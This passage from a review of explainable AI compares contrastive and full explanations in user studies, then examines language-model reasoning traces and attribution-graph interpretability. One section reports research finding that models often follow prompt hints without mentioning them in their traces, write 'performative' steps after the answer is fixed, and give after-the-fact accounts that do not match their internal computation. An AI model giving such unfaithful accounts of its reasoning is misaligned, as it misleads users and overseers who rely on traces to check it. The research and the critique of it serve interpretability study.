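Another passage in the paper swaps the two figures for full explanations, but this doesn't change the order in either row. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive than with full explanations for both the robot (*p* = 0.009) and the drone (*p* = 0.042). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation, so the gap may come partly from full explanations lowering trust, not only from contrastive ones raising it.

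Participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. In two scenes, people with full explanations were significantly less confident of this than people who got no explanation (*p* = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

The wording of the full explanations is another possible reason. In the first pancake scene, the robot gives three separate reasons: it has not collected the ingredients, it has not collected everything it needs, and it wants to collect everything it needs. In two of the drone scenes, the drone is delivering supplies, but its full explanation mentions a task to guide a first responder. Readers who noticed this mismatch had good reason to doubt the system. A better-written full explanation might have done less harm.

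Higher trust was appropriate in this study because the robot and the drone behaved sensibly in every scene. The results can't show whether a short contrastive answer would also make people trust a bad decision.

At the end, all participants saw both explanations for each scene and said which they preferred. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenes and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The two scenes where they preferred the full explanation were the same two where it had lowered confidence. Among people who had read only one kind of explanation, those who read the contrastive kind and those who read the full kind rated its quality about the same, and did not differ significantly on whether it had the right amount of detail.

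### Shorter answers and the load of reading them

Winikoff expected contrastive explanations to lower cognitive load because they are shorter, but he did not measure load. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because in the house-price experiments described earlier, people read simple charts faster than detailed ones but reported the same mental effort.

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, did ask about cognitive load. Each of their 698 participants read about one decision, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and ranked six explanations of it. A complete explanation listed every cause. Three shorter ones compared the person affected with a hypothetical version of themselves, with their own past, or with someone who got the opposite result. The other two compared the person with similar people who got the same result.

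People found it significantly harder to tell important information from unimportant in the complete explanation than in four of the others, which supports the idea that leaving causes out saves effort. But they ranked the complete explanation best for helping them understand the decision, and it came first on trust, usefulness and overall preference. The exception was the refused loan, where people preferred being told what would have got them the loan, or how they differed from someone who got it.

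These rankings don't show how large the differences were, and nobody was tested on their understanding. People may simply feel better informed by a longer list. For example, with the patients' risk scores, most participants preferred the rule lists that they understood less well.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), a study of ship navigation, seems to suggest the opposite about load. Four experienced ship's officers supervised a simulated system that proposes manoeuvres to avoid collisions. The system gives each possible course penalties for collision risk, breaking the rules of navigation, leaving the planned route and so on, then chooses the course with the lowest total. To explain its choice, it compares the proposed course with the original route and one other manoeuvre. For each comparison, it mentions only the penalty on which the proposed course has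 the biggest advantage.

Suppose the proposed turn has a collision cost of 2 and a route cost of 3, while the original route has a collision cost of 9 and no route cost. The officer reads that the turn keeps a safer distance from the other ship, but not that it makes the route longer, because that counts against the proposal. Such explanations are very short, but they only give reasons for the system's proposal, whereas the exercise explanations at least included what the other option did better.

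Jose and colleagues report that the explanations can increase workload, but they base this on a question about how the explanations affected the officers' ability to react quickly, which is not the same as workload. All four officers also had the explanations in every trial, so there was no condition without them for comparison. The officers' comments suggest that the effect depends on the situation. One paid little attention to the explanations in a simple encounter because the course on the map was clear enough. Another thought they could shorten reaction times when there were several ships.

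### Who was at fault on the road

The full results of the driving study mentioned earlier, in Omeiza's *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), suggest that it is too strong to say contrastive explanations did not improve understanding, as the study seemed to show. According to *Towards Accountability*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, the type of explanation matters mostly in emergencies and collisions.

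The study had 101 participants in four groups. They looked at 24 illustrated scenes with a self-driving car, each with one type of explanation, and then took a quiz of 30 questions without explanations.

| Explanation | People | Average score out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Why-not | 24 | 20.2 |
| Why | 27 | 17.8 |
| What the car is doing, without a reason | 26 | 16.1 |
| What-if | 24 | 15.5 |

Omeiza reports no significant difference between why-not and why explanations overall. The published averages and standard deviations imply a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, with a *p*-value of about 0.10 after correction for comparing four groups. With about 25 people per group, the study could easily miss a real difference of that size.

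People given why-not explanations scored significantly higher than those given why-explanations on two of the quiz's three parts, which asked who had broken the rules of the road (*p* = 0.007) and what the car would do next (*p* = 0.04). Predicting a system's next action is a common test of understanding, so the second result is some evidence of a gain in understanding. The group with why-explanations scored highest on the third part, which asked people to choose the statement that best described a scene.

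The why-not explanations were longer than the theory recommends. For near misses and collisions, Omeiza's template added an emphatic statement of the relevant road rule, which could help people decide who was at fault whether or not the explanation was contrastive. But the added rule can't fully explain the better results, because in scenes with emergency vehicles the templates called for the same content in both kinds of explanation, and the why-not group still did significantly better (*p* < 0.001).

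Participants nevertheless rated the why-explanations higher on average than the why-not explanations (3.83 versus 3.34 out of 5, *p* = 0.048). As with the pancake robot, people's opinion of an explanation poorly predicted its effect on them. The study did not measure effort.

### What a wrong guess costs

A contrastive answer may leave out what the reader wanted to know if it uses a different foil from the one they have in mind.

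This probably happened in the two scenes in which people preferred full explanations. In one, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the contrastive explanation is that the robot has a spatula. A reader who wonders why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needs to know that the first side was done, which only the full explanation includes. Winikoff suggests this reason for the result.

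The other scene is similar. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. The obvious question is why it isn't guiding the rescuer. But the contrastive explanation used charging straight away as its foil, so people read that the drone was not yet at the charging station. The explanation left out the low battery, the real reason for the change of plan.

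A simple calculation shows how good a guess has to be. Suppose the full answer has *F* reasons, the contrastive answer has *c*, and the program guesses the right foil with probability *p*. If the guess is wrong, the reader asks again and gets the full answer. On average, they read *c* + (1 − *p*)*F* reasons, which is fewer than *F* when

*p* > *c* / *F*

For the coffee agent, whose contrastive answer has two reasons and whose full answer has six, guessing has to succeed more than one time in three to be worthwhile. If the full answer had 12 reasons and the contrastive one still had two, one time in six would be enough. By this measure, even a mediocre guess is worthwhile for a complicated system. But the calculation leaves out the effort of asking again. It also assumes that readers notice when an answer doesn't address their question, and a reader who accepts the spatula as the reason won't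 ask about the pancake.

The foil can also influence what people do. In the exercise experiment, people who rejected the AI's suggestion were more likely to choose the foil if they had seen it. They chose random foils about as often as predicted ones. Since the predicted foil was never the right answer, some of the people who were right to doubt the AI may have replaced one wrong answer with another.

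A program can avoid guessing which foil the user has in mind by covering every possible one. Winikoff's method does this when a question doesn't include a foil, and keeps any reason that matters for at least one alternative. For the coffee agent, the answer then includes all six reasons, so the contrast doesn't shorten it.

The system can also ask users which alternative they want to compare. Three of the four ship's officers wanted to choose it themselves, and one of the four said that comparisons with a slower speed were unnecessary because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. A short menu of likely alternatives might suit such users. Asking has drawbacks too, at least when people must commit to an answer first. In the exercise experiment, people who did so felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil, and they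 learned no more.

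## Language models: reasoning traces and circuit diagrams

The coffee agent could have done only a few other things, so a program could list every foil. A large language model, a neural network that continues text, has far more options. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. A why-not question about a single token can have tens of thousands of foils, and one about a whole answer can have a practically unlimited number. A how-explanation would have to cover what the model does with any text.

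Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A user who wants to know why a model gave an answer can read this text, but it may not contain the real reason.

### Why this word rather than that one

*Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the unfinished sentence "Amanda was respected by some". Suppose a model continues it with "waitresses". An ordinary feature attribution scores each word of the prompt by how much it contributed to that choice. A contrastive one subtracts the word's contribution to a foil. With invented scores for two of the words:

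| Word in the prompt | Push towards "waitresses" | Push towards "waitress" | Push towards "pictures" |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| respected | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The differences are 2 for "some" and 0 for "respected" when the alternative is "waitress", so "some" explains the plural. They are 0 and 3 when the alternative is "pictures", so "respected" explains why the next word is a kind of person. In 2022, Yin and Neubig calculated such differences from gradients, which measure how much a score changes when the input changes very slightly. The results only approximate the effect of deleting or replacing a word, which is a much bigger change.

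*CELL your Model* (2024) explains whole answers by changing the prompt. In one example, a model answers a question about right-wing conservatism by suggesting that political trends are complex. Without the word "right-wing" in the prompt, it would have given the opposite answer. The paper calls this a contrastive explanation, but it is closer to a counterfactual one.

Local contrasts can also combine into a global explanation. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) studies reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. The method rewords one of two answers and checks whether the reward model still prefers the same answer. Many such comparisons show what the model generally favours, without anyone examining its internal parts.

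### How a trace can leave out the reason

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, looks like a mechanistic why-explanation because it goes through the steps to one answer in order, like Ana's path through the loan tree. But her path is the computation itself, whereas a trace is more text generated by the network, and the answer may depend on something the trace doesn't mention.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt shapes the trace and the trace determines the answer, while the other route bypasses the trace. Suppose a bank asks a language model about Ana's application, and the prompt mentions that the branch manager wants to reject her. The trace discusses only her income and debt, and the answer is "reject". A researcher can test the trace by deleting the manager's opinion from the prompt. If the answer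 changes to "approve", the trace left out something that affected the answer. The researcher can also change Ana's income in the trace to €90,000. If the answer is still "reject", it probably didn't depend on the income figure in the trace.

Tests like these have repeatedly found unfaithful traces. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 showed that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in the trace. Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that traces can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing steps long after its answer is fixed.

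Explanations that a model gives afterwards can be wrong too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. Internally, one path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

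Some traces are more reliable than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work from 2025 that found a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to perform well. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the test used only one kind of hint. A user who sees a single trace usually can't tell whether it is faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) examines the model's internal states and finds that faithful and unfaithful traces differ in how information moves through the layers, not in any one layer.

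### What people take from a trace

Even a faithful trace may be hard to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of trace with 25 readers each. Every reader saw five questions about events that happened at the same time, with their answers and traces. The raw traces came from DeepSeek R1, and a second model turned them into two other kinds, summaries of under 100 words and explanations written after the fact. The fourth kind was a correct trace that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

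| What people read | Mental demand | Frustration | "I could follow each step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 4.65 | 4.58 | 3.46 |
| Summary | 2.87 | 2.04 | 4.54 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 2.92 | 2.42 | 4.28 |
| Correct trace from a program | 2.31 | 2.42 | 4.84 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they look like averages, since the median of whole-number ratings would end in .0 or .5. The difference in mental demand between raw and program-made traces was significant, but the groups overlapped more than the table suggests. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen reader of a raw trace would report more mental demand than a randomly chosen reader of a program-made trace about 69% of the time, counting each tie as half.

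Readers reported the lowest mental demand with the program-made traces, which Bhambri and colleagues conclude were the easiest to follow. But readers also reported more effort with these traces (2.86) than with summaries (2.39) or later explanations (2.17). All four kinds of text explained single answers, so scope can't account for the differences, though length might. The study measured only readers' opinions, not their understanding.

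The same paper used the four kinds of trace to train other models. Raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, so text that is useful for training can be unpleasant to read.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such texts help people notice wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. The AI's answer was wrong for four of the eight. Participants earned an extra 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25:

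| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, because half of the answers were wrong.

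Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right from wrong. Their table doesn't support this well for raw traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two. People who saw raw traces also judged as many answers correctly as people who saw both sides. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation.

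The differences may also be due to chance. If explanations had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 54% and 60% would appear about one time in five, even if we treat each group's roughly 200 judgments as independent.

The researchers compare the arguments for and against to contrastive explanations. The foil is only that the answer is wrong, with no particular alternative. A different model wrote the arguments, so they are about the problem, not how the first model reached its answer. Participants rated raw traces and summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer, although those who read raw traces judged the answers as well as anyone else. Participants did not rate their effort.

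Better formatting might make traces less tiring to read. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argues that long unstructured traces overload working memory. His system splits a trace into steps that readers can check separately, each with its goal, assumptions and result. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. Participants rated this version significantly more useful and easier to use than a standard trace, but these ratings are again opinions.

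*ReTrace* (2025) presents reasoning traces as interactive diagrams. Participants in its study had to summarise the model's strategy, find the step at which the model became confident and point out redundant steps. The study also recorded reading time and NASA-TLX workload. Because a trace may be unfaithful, these questions can test whether people understood the trace but not whether they understood the model.

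### From a prompt to a circuit diagram

Researchers have to look inside the network to explain the computation itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a method that draws the computation behind one output token as an "attribution graph". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. One of the paper's prompts requires the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly completes it with "Austin".

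The researchers first build a replacement for part of the network, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. The replacement consists of features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. They train it to reproduce the outputs of the layers it replaces, with a penalty for using many features at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.

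This replacement model is only a rough copy. The best replacement for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that make the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens.

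The second step is to draw the graph. Its nodes include the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. An arrow from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength

*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>*s*</sub> × *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>

where *a* is how active the source is and *w* is the weight of the connection. With invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2. If nothing else is connected to "say Austin", its total input is 3.2.

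A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so in the third step an algorithm prunes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, and the researchers group those with similar roles by hand. In the resulting diagram for Dallas, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also leads directly to "Austin".

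The last step is to test the diagram on the original model, since the replacement may work differently. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, as expected from the diagram. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Such tests are fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues found that the original and replacement models responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

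### Mechanistic but local

An attribution graph is mechanistic, but it covers only one token of one answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in a review of circuit research by five organisations, call these graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

The replacement model also has weights that are the same for every prompt, which could in principle provide a how-explanation. Most of these weights are hard to interpret, partly because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they looked only at features active in a set of 10,000 addition problems. For example, they found that features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". This explanation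 is global and mechanistic, but it covers only one narrow skill.

Another reason why-not questions are difficult is that the graphs normally show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph explaining why the model names Michael Jordan's sport rather than declining would have to include the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", a name unfamiliar to the model, much as comparing Ana with Carla singles out Ana's debt.

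### How long a graph takes to read

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, they say, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though checking it can take longer. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says the work takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. These figures are the researchers' impressions of their own work, not measurements.

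An explanation can therefore be as local as possible and still take an expert hours to understand. The argument that local explanations are easy depends on their being short, as a path through a decision tree is, but explaining a single token from a large network takes much more detail. Ameisen and colleagues used pruning and an interactive display to try to reduce the cognitive load, but still describe their graphs as complex and time-consuming.

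Most of that time goes into producing an explanation. The finished Dallas diagram has only a few labelled boxes, and someone who has never seen an attribution graph could probably follow it quickly. It also leaves out much of the graph behind it. No study appears to have measured how much effort readers put into either version or what they learn from it.

### Using language models to read the graphs

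In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found no automatic way of grouping features that covered all the cases they needed. By late 2026, several research groups had automated this step:

| Method | How it groups features | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | Tests features on related prompts and applies fixed rules | 40 of 49 successful swaps, against 38 |
| ADAG | Compares what activates features and which outputs they promote | Labels predict effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65) |
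| Direct grouping | Gives descriptions of the features to a language model | A language model matches features to groups more often (81% against 67%) |

The swaps in the first row resemble the one that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) took prompts about 49 other states and tried to make the model answer "Austin". Random features never produced that answer. The comparison with people is only partial, because human labels existed only for the Dallas graph, and the automatic method supplied the features for the other states in both conditions. The method succeeded in 73% of swaps across all pairs of states, but in only 19% for the first names of painters.

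*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process, including the labels. One language model describes a group of features, and another uses the description to predict what the group does. The figures in the table are correlations between predicted and actual effects on the output. Human and automatic labels were equally good for predicting which words activate a group. ADAG also works directly with the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by the same team, had found that neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features. If that holds up, researchers may not need to train a substitute first.

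The third method is the simplest. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe the features and then sort the descriptions into groups. The method identified the intermediate step, such as Texas, for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Annotating a heavily pruned graph cost about five cents, so 1,000 would cost about $50. A researcher who spent one to two hours on each graph would need six months to a year.

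Patel and colleagues processed 1,000 graphs from sentences in Wikipedia. A language model picked out ten for people to review, and two of these turned out to be interesting. In one, features for rivers were active when the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the sentence doesn't mention water. The model's continuation named a river, so it may have been planning ahead.

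Automation has clearly reduced the work of labeling graphs, but the evidence comes mostly from small models and simple factual questions. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues' labels were too coarse to show the known structure. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to derive the final circuits. The scores in the last two rows of the table also come from language models, so they don't show that people find the automatic labels easier to understand.

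Other work addresses gaps in the graphs themselves. The 2025 method did not explain attention patterns, so it could miss how a model chose the right option in a multiple-choice question. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring attribution graphs, now supports a version that includes attention, which the research group OpenMOSS made for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal states into ordinary text. Text would be easier to read than a graph, but like a reasoning trace, a fluent description may not match the computation. Researchers would still have to check it by intervening in the model.
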